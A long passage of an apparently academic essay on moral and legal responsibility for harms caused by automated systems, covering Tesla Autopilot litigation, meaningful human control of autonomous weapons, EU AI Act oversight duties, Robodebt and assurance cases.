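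Her cases support the argument against designers and deployers mainly through their details, because showing that the pilots took too much of the blame does not by itself show that the designers deserved it. The managers at Three Mile Island and the engineers at Airbus each knew of a particular weakness and had a precaution available, which is the kind of foresight the argument depends on. It is less clear that anyone at Airbus foresaw what the stall warning would do at such an extreme angle.

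### Designing with the affected people in mind

A theory of who must answer for harm should also cover what designers ought to do beforehand. The best-known approach to this is value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards. Designers ask whom the system will affect and which values are at stake, study how those people behave and what they care about, and work out which technical features would support or undermine those values. They do this work together and return to each part as the product changes. They pay particular attention to indirect stakeholders, the people a system affects even though they never use it.

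The direct users of the hospital robots are the pharmacists and nurses, and the patients in the corridor are indirect stakeholders. A team that began with the patients would have asked how someone with a drip stand moves and where she stops to rest. Designers who spent a few evenings on a ward would have seen staff steer patients towards the walls. They might then have put a stop button on the robot and slowed it down near beds. Starting with the patients is also a practical way to meet Porter's fairness condition, because designers have to identify the people at risk before they can ask whether the risk to them is fair.

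The method is better at revealing conflicts than settling them. Slower robots are safer for patients in the corridor but worse for a patient waiting for painkillers, and designers cannot learn how to weigh one against the other by carefully observing both. The method also gives a company little reason to bother if safety costs money and other people suffer the accidents.

### The design-defect test

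Product liability law gives companies such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that liability is different from moral responsibility, though people often conflate the two. But the legal test for a defective design comes close to the moral question of whether the makers should have built something safer.

Turner and Richardson (1999) explain how the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake hose has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If every car of that model has the same weak hose because the engineers specified it, the car has a design defect, and the standard is closer to negligence. The injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative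 design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. A flaw in a learned model is usually in every copy, so it is more like a design defect. Courts in some states, including Florida, also consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which makes the company's advertising relevant.

Suppose a company is about to sell 200,000 cars with a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A monitor that checks whether the driver is watching would cost $40 a car, or $8 million. Without it, each car has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal crash that the monitor would have prevented, so the company should expect two such crashes. If it values each at $13 million, close to the figure American transport officials use for preventing a death, the expected loss is $26 million. The monitor would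 be worth fitting even if it prevented only a third of that loss.

The company can calculate that two cars are expected to crash without knowing which two or whom they will kill. Matthias's point that a machine's behaviour in particular situations can't be predicted is true of these cars, but it doesn't excuse the company.

The calculation leaves out people who are injured but survive, and it treats the 1-in-100,000 chance as known, when for a new and opaque system it may be little better than a guess. It also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them. The driver bought the car, enjoys the convenience and has accepted some of the risk, while a pedestrian has done none of this. If the monitor cost $140, the total would be $28 million, and the calculation would favour leaving it out, even though nobody had asked the pedestrian to accept the risk. A company could count bystanders'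 deaths more heavily, but it would need a moral argument to decide how much more.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The victims in the best-known lawsuit of this kind were bystanders. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S, which had Autopilot, through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

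The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and that its marketing led people to trust the system too much. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was alone at fault, because he was not looking at the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

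The verdict is not yet final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief on 9 July, lists the case as pending. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla had asked the judge to cut the punitive damages to about $23 million under a limit in Florida law. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against any punitive award, because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and because, in its view, Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

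The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains more broadly that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. This is a weak defence when a feature is cheap and effective, because a whole industry could then avoid liability by leaving it out. A better concern behind the complaint is that juries consider a design only after it has killed someone, without seeing the people it may have saved.

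### Hindsight

That worry applies to moral judgement as well. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff began publishing in 1975, people told how an event turned out overestimated how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. The distinction between kinds and instances may make this error worse, because after any accident a critic can describe it as an instance of some kind the maker could have foreseen.

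The best protection against hindsight is to judge people by the information they had at the time, such as test results, complaints and rejected designs. Porter suggests requiring final decision-makers to give their names and record their reasons. However, if courts and critics considered only a company's records, they would judge a company that never investigated a risk less harshly than one that investigated it and took a chance. So people must also answer for what a reasonable investigation would have found, though hindsight can distort that judgement too. A partial remedy is to agree before release on what the makers must test and show, which is the idea behind assurance cases.

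### Too many hands

Critics may also say that tracing a harm to everyone who helped design, approve and deploy a system leaves each of them with too little responsibility to matter. Porter imagines telling the injured child's mother that the members of three or more groups are all responsible, and admits that this would hardly comfort her.

Her answer is to focus on the people who made the last relevant decision in each group: those who confirmed that the system was ready, those who approved it, and those who decided to use it. This excludes a researcher whose discovery ended up in the product. She would also assign more responsibility to people who played a larger part. Her approach keeps the list manageable, but companies could exploit it. If a company knows that whoever signs the final form will take the blame, it can give the form to a junior manager who has no real power to refuse, making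 him a moral crumple zone like the people in Elish's cases.

Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability, under which those best placed to prevent a harm must pay for it even if nobody can prove they were at fault. This avoids the search for individuals to blame and gives the company a reason to control its staff and suppliers. Porter thinks victims who are told that a corporation is responsible will still ask which decisions led to the harm, who made them and why. Strict liability could make those answers harder to get, because a victim who does not have to prove fault has less need to uncover what happened inside the company.

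### Users who ignore warnings

McGee should have been watching the road. It can seem unfair to hold a company responsible when it told customers how to use its product safely and one of them did not follow the instructions.

But companies can foresee that some people will ignore a warning. A company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars knows that some drivers will look at their phones. Makers of medicine bottles know that some parents will leave the bottles within reach of a toddler, so they fit childproof caps as well as printing a warning. Similarly, under American product liability law, a warning does not make up for the lack of a reasonably safe design. The case for a better design is stronger when the person in danger is a bystander, who never had a chance to read the warning.

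None of this excuses the driver. The jury in Miami blamed McGee more than Tesla, and it is consistent to hold both that he was badly careless and that Tesla should have expected some of its customers to be. A maker's responsibility shrinks as misuse becomes harder to prevent. If Tesla had fitted a good monitor and a driver had fooled it by hanging a weight on the steering wheel, he would have defeated the precaution that the company owed to other people on the road. Porter likewise sets aside cases in which a user knowingly misuses a system against its engineers' intentions. The harder cases involve users who try to follow the instructions and cannot. If a company tells people to supervise a machine for hours and take over within seconds, and they are unable to, the warning only determines in advance who will be blamed.

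## The view that people must keep meaningful control

A driver who cannot take over in time has very little control, even with a steering wheel. Some philosophers, and many of the governments that want rules on autonomous weapons, think nobody should put a machine into use unless people keep "meaningful human control" of it, even if its maker has promised to take responsibility for the result. The phrase comes from the debate about weapons, where a British campaign group called Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

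### Three objections to autonomous weapons

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the principle of meaningful human control combines three objections to autonomous weapons. One is that machines cannot draw the distinctions that the laws of war require. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A sensor may recognise a truck, but whether destroying it justifies killing the people nearby depends on the military situation and on who those people are. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed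 at people would not create a significant risk of violations, whether against civilians or against wounded and surrendering soldiers.

This objection depends on how well the machines perform. If a weapon one day made these distinctions better than frightened young soldiers do, the same reasoning would favor using it.

The Holy See has raised another objection, that it is wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. The remaining objection is Sparrow's, that nobody would be accountable for the deaths.

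Better sensors would resolve only the first of these objections, and giving a commander real control over the weapon's choices would resolve only the one about accountability. People who hold any of the three can support "meaningful human control", which helps to explain why the phrase is both popular and vague.

### Harming people through a machine

Whether delegating a killing is wrong in itself depends partly on whether the principles that govern harm by people also apply to machines. The Iowa Supreme Court faced a simple version of this question in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). A couple had rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door, and it hit a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The court upheld damages against the couple, on the principle that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person.

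On this reasoning, the principles extend to machines through the duties of the people who set them up, as with the couple and their shotgun. Similarly, an officer could use an autonomous weapon only against people she would be allowed to attack herself. This rules out a weapon that cannot recognise surrender but seems to allow one that can, so the reasoning does not show that delegation is always wrong.

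However, permission to harm somebody can lapse. A soldier may shoot at an enemy until the enemy drops his rifle. A soldier who is there can see this and hold fire, but an officer who launched a weapon two hours earlier cannot. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying civilians. Anyone who delegates an attack on that bus to a machine needs one that would hold back for the same reasons a person would.

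Other permissions do not seem to transfer at all. If a driver's brakes fail and she swerves away from a lorry into a cyclist, people may excuse her because she had half a second to react and her own life was at stake. A company that programs the same swerve years in advance has neither excuse, so it needs some other justification for putting the cyclist at risk.

People can also be merciful. A soldier may spare an enemy he is entitled to kill, and perhaps everyone in a war is owed the chance that an enemy will spare them. This is probably the best argument that delegation is wrong in itself, but by the same reasoning, long-range artillery seems wrong too, because its crews never see the people they hit. Defenders of the argument can reply that an artillery crew knows what it is firing at, but A News points out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it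 will strike, or when and where.

### Why being in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that putting a person in the loop is not enough to ensure meaningful control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information or the options to change anything that matters. Even someone who intentionally launches an attack may not understand what the weapon can do, or may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances. Criminal courts normally require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a state that appointed such a person to take responsibility would be treating them unfairly and might also fail to convict them.

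Scholars also disagree about whether an operator must be involved at the time of each attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that today's procedures ensure it. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who says a general would have to judge whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Procedures that order her to consider these questions do not ensure that she is able to.

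For a better test, they turn to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", which requires the process behind an action to respond to reasons and to be the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help an injured neighbour, but his fear keeps him indoors, so the process does not respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons well, but the process is not hers. To make it her own, she would have to believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them.

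Some philosophers believe that responsibility requires a special human power to escape ordinary causes. If they are right, responsibility may disappear whenever people hand a decision to a machine. Fischer and Ravizza require only that a person act through the right kind of process, one that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that part of this process can lie outside the person's head. They treat the weapon as part of the process by which a commander acts, and propose the tracking and tracing conditions to specify what would make that larger process reason-responsive and the commander's own.

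### The tracking condition

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between people and the result.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While you are making coffee, rain stops play and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, which Federer won. You come back, see match point in the recording, and turn off the television believing that Federer is this year's champion. Play resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick argues that knowledge has to track the facts, meaning that if the facts had been different, the belief would have been different too.

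A weapon that reports no children at a target may be right by luck. It tracks the facts only if it would have reported children had there been any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a system tracks the facts if the test pictures share the quirks of the training pictures.

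The condition requires a system to respond to human reasons as well as to facts. If the people behind a weapon would have reason to call off an attack because children are present, the weapon must not attack. No machine will manage this every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold for each use. People can also make the condition easier to meet by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet it in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

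### The tracing condition

A system meets the tracing condition only if at least one person who designs or uses it understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that other people may fairly hold him or her to account for those effects.

This extends the reasoning about the drunk driver to many people and their machines. One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot should normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, so he has to exercise his judgement before he flies, by checking, or having others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. If the designers made checking impossible, they may be responsible.

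It matters that the same person understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the army is responsible for how it is used. Commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone is sincere and nobody is misusing the weapon. The hospital had much the same problem with its robots, since the engineer and the manager each had half of the understanding.

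It is unclear how much understanding the condition requires when a model is opaque. If someone has to know why the model labels each object as it does, hardly any modern learned system is under meaningful control. If knowing how often and in what conditions the model fails is enough, many carefully tested systems qualify, but Matthias can still say that nobody foresaw the particular error that hurt the victim. The weaker reading is probably the only workable one, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to need it, since they allow systems that work by probabilities. But anyone who adopts it accepts that people can be responsible for kinds of error without predicting each instance.

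### A car that switches between drivers

Each condition can fail while the other holds. For example, an engineer might travel home in a car that can drive itself on motorways and returns control to the driver when asked. She helped to design the handover, knows exactly what the car can do, and accepts that she will have to answer for what happens. On the motorway she sees two people changing a tyre on the hard shoulder, which is a good reason to move over a lane. The software leaves no extra room for people on the shoulder, and it takes four seconds to give back the steering. At 110 kilometres an hour the car covers about 120 metres in that time, and it passes very close to them.

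The case meets the tracing condition because the engineer understands the car and her own position, but it fails the tracking condition because neither the car alone nor the two together could act on a reason that she plainly saw. If the car had hit somebody, there would have been a person to hold responsible, but that would have done little for the people with the tyre.

Now suppose the company fixes both faults and sells the car to a man who commutes on the same motorway. The car moves over for people on the shoulder, slows for roadworks and lets ambulances through. It responds to everything he would want it to, so the tracking condition holds. But he can also switch the system on elsewhere, and he believes it would work just as well on a country lane. The engineers know it would not, but the driver accepts responsibility under the sales contract, so they regard country lanes as his problem.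 As a result, nobody both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it.

Nothing has gone wrong yet, but nobody is well placed to stop what may happen when the driver turns off the motorway. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody in the chain who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, and say that tracing is more than a way to find someone to blame. In this case, that might mean training and licensing drivers, after research into what they can do when a car asks them to take over. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case described a similar split between Tesla and its drivers.

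### Whose reasons the system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but do not say whose. The reasons could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislature's. They also say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, because it responds to her reasons. Yet they define tracking in terms of relevant *moral* reasons, and her reasons are hardly moral.

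Herman Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" can mean two things here. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, such as the commander's hope of winning the battle. A normative reason counts for or against an act whether or not the person cares about it, as the civilians in the way count against the attack. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control has to track normative reasons, because a machine that follows people's motives may follow terrible ones.

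His reading oddly implies that the commander's weapon would no longer be under meaningful human control, although she is plainly to blame for what it did. A defender could say that she is to blame because of tracing, since she understood the weapon and what people would rightly think of her. That seems right, but it means that tracking explains less about who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp sees a related difficulty. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that everybody has the same normative reasons. If so, a machine that responds to those reasons isn't responding to anyone in particular, and tracking cannot help identify who is responsible. He concludes that the account needs reasons that belong to particular people, as a parent has a special reason to protect her own child. But these reasons can conflict. A passenger has a special reason to want her car to protect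 her, while a pedestrian in front of it has a special reason to want it to protect him instead. Designers then have to choose whose reasons the car should respond to.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that in ordinary traffic the car should obey the public rules of the road and some unwritten conventions, but not an individual driver's private interpretation of them. This is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about whose interests should count and does not follow from the idea of control. They acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about such judgements.

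### When the reasons do not settle it

Kozlovski (2025) asks what happens when reasons do not settle the action. In Danaher's example, a doctor can save only one of two patients, and the reasons for saving each may neither outweigh the other nor exactly balance. If software made the choice, it would respond to the relevant reasons whether it chose the younger patient or the older one. The tracking condition permits both, so something else has to determine the choice, possibly the order in which a clerk typed the names or an accident of the training data.

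One could send all such cases back to a person. She has no further reasons to consult either, but she can at least commit to a choice and defend it as her own. This works for a hospital with a few hard cases a week but not for a car in an emergency. Another option is to agree on a tie-breaking rule beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept being held accountable for the outcome. By the same logic, a hospital keeps control of the choice if it openly adopts a lottery between equally strong claims, but not if it never asked how its software breaks ties, even if the results are equally random.

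### Turning the conditions into requirements

An engineer cannot do much with an instruction to "track the relevant moral reasons". Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a development team could work towards:

- The team states in which morally significant situations the system may operate. This adds a moral side to the usual operating domain.
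- The people and the machine have adequate and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other.
- Nobody carries more responsibility than his or her ability and authority to control the system justify.
- There are explicit links between what the machine does and what people did who knew that they were morally responsible.

The first property would have required someone to decide whether the hospital robots could run among frail patients. The second would have required the nurse to know how the robots might misread a drip stand, and the robots to have a map that showed the ward move. Under the third, the nurse either would not have been responsible for six robots she could not see, or would have had fewer robots and a view of the corridor. A record of who sent the robots out and what that person knew would have partly met the fourth.

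These properties are much easier to discuss in a design meeting than the original conditions, but they are not specifications. A team can write down an operating domain and keep good records, but it is much harder to check whether a nurse's and a learned model's representations of a corridor are "compatible" when nobody can fully describe the model's. The list also doesn't define how much of each property is enough, so the team still has to set the threshold that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open.

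### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put a version of this view into law without using the phrase "meaningful control". Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act excludes purely military systems, including the weapons that started the debate. Article 14 also does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

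The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. It must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This includes risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider has to build oversight measures into the product where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

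- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the situation calls for;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

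Deployers must carry out the oversight measures that the provider assigns to them. Article 26 also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office would not comply if it gave this job to a junior clerk who had to approve 300 decisions a day and had no power to reject any.

Together, these duties come fairly close to meeting the tracing condition, since they require a person who understands the system's limits and has the authority to act on that understanding. They do less to meet the tracking condition, because a system could have an excellent stop button and still respond badly to the relevant reasons. Other parts of the Act deal with accuracy and risk management. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained person can do everything on the list, and the policy researcher Ben Green has criticised oversight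 rules for assuming that people can.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

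### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, 128 countries have ratified the convention, and they decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a "set of elements" for a future instrument without settling whether it would be binding.

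The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful" control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep two of the safeguards in a later draft: an assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The call for these qualities was the part of the draft closest to the tracing condition, because a commander can hardly understand a weapon that lacks them. The ICRC wanted to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such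 as tanks and radars.

The experts agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics. The experts' Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, was more positive. In a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says that the measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

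Governments also disagree about what the words on control mean. In a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day, Türkiye says that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree that control need not be constant. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its own form. Under Russia's approach, a government could count a person who presses a button by reflex as human control.

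When the convention's members met in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to spend two more years developing an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a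 binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and Russia and the United States say it is sufficient. Supporters of a treaty may not wait for them. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In March, The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* had reported In den Bosch's warning that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the Geneva talks failed. Those countries could then agree on stricter rules, but the rules would not bind countries that stayed out.

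## The view that safety must be proved before use

Article 14 and the proposals for a weapons treaty both rely on a person who can step in when a machine goes wrong. Safety engineers tend to put the main safeguard earlier, requiring anyone who wants to use a system to first produce evidence that it is safe, which others can check. The plan may still include a supervisor, but they must then show that she can stop the machine in time. Before sending its robots into a corridor with patients on drips, the hospital would have had to show that they could share it safely, and giving a nurse a tablet would not have been enough to show this.

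### Green's survey of oversight rules

Governments often settle for the tablet, as Green found in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and read academic and press coverage of AI regulation. He also collected manuals, policies and court rulings on two disputed kinds of American software: risk scores for criminal defendants, and a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child neglect. This gave him 41 documents that dealt with human oversight of government algorithms, which he sorted by the principle each one emphasised:

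- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are significant.
- Fourteen insist that a person keep discretion. The developer of COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, tells staff to override the score when their professional judgement differs.
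- Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The person should understand the algorithm, have the authority to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

These numbers do not measure how common each approach is, because Green did not sample at random. Ten of the fourteen documents on discretion are about the two American tools he had singled out.

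Green finds two flaws in all three approaches. First, people cannot do what the policies ask of them, since in most of the experiments he reviews they accept bad advice and override good advice. Second, a rule requiring oversight makes a bad system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software that it would never run unsupervised.

Green's best example of the second flaw is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any.

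In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had been careless, but they were also taking blame for the system's failure, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. That error rate might be tolerable in a tool that only produces leads, if somebody checks every lead properly. Detroit's arrangement depended on that checking, and Green objects that no policy he found requires agencies to test whether their staff can do it.

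### Institutional oversight

Green would make agencies do this testing under what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. Green rules out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the agency can rely mainly on the software. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

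If people and software are to work together, the agency also needs evidence of how they perform together. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool, followed by monitoring after launch. Monitoring could show, for example, whether officials override the tool more often for one racial group than another.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved the report. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

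The burden of proof falls almost entirely on the algorithm. An office whose staff are slow and biased can carry on without permission, so a strict rule could protect a process that is worse than the software. Green replies that an agency can reform its work in other ways, which is true but may not help people whose claims are waiting. A council could also vote for a system that treats an unpopular minority badly, which is presumably one reason he wants some uses ruled out before any vote.

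### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of Green's proposal because its central flaw was visible before it started. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what each person had declared.

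Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully declares no income for those months. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and flags her as having worked while she claimed. Unless she can produce old payslips or bank statements to prove she didn't, she is likely to get a bill.

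In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. It had wrongly collected about A$750 million from roughly 380,000 people. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. When tribunal members later ruled against individual debts, the department continued to send out bills and did not appeal. An appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme. Holmes recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them,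 and set up a body to audit such decisions.

The calculation was not opaque in the way a learned model is. Anyone who saw it written down could have predicted that it would go wrong for people with irregular earnings, which many people on benefits have. But the public could not see the legal advice. Green's first stage would have required a written justification, but officials who left a legal problem out of a Cabinet proposal might have left it out of a report too. The outside review in his second stage would probably have mattered more.

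Supporters of human oversight can also cite Robodebt as evidence. Until the scheme began, staff usually investigated a mismatch, and sometimes contacted the employer, before deciding that somebody owed money. The government saved money by removing that step.

### How an assurance case works

Safety engineers call the kind of justification Green asks for an assurance case. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt such cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, and regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often ask for one before they approve a system.

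The argument starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the hospital robots, the main claim would be that they are acceptably safe on the wards. That depends on their keeping a safe distance from anyone on foot, which depends on the vision model recognising patients who are attached to equipment. The evidence for that would be a test on video of patients with drip stands, walking frames and wheelchairs. The engineer had very little such video, so writing the argument out would have shown her where it was weakest. The conclusion is always provisional, and anyone who finds a faulty step can reopen it.

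Engineers have mostly used assurance cases for physical safety. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend them to ethics. The main claim of an ethics case is that nobody affected by a system could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in its intended setting. The paper's example is an invented robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a 5-mile-wide area.

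The team making the case starts by listing everyone who might benefit, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each group, it records the benefit, how likely it is, how much it matters to them, and how somebody will check that it continues. Passengers might travel more cheaply, and residents might breathe cleaner air. Porter and colleagues want evidence for these claims because, in a line they quote from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

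The team then does the same for harm. Besides injuries, this includes stress, loss of privacy for people the cars film, taxi drivers' loss of work, and the risk to pedestrians whom the vision model detects less well because few people like them appeared in its training data.

The next requirement is respect for autonomy, meaning people's ability to live by their own reasons. The cars should not manipulate or deceive anyone. They should respond to what people care about, so a taxi carrying a woman alone at night should not stop to pick up a drunken stag party. People should be able to consent to the service or opt out of it, and where this is impractical, a trustworthy regulator may consent for them. People nearby should be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning car. Much of this resembles the tracking condition and the demand for a stop button, but here the team must show all this before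 launch.

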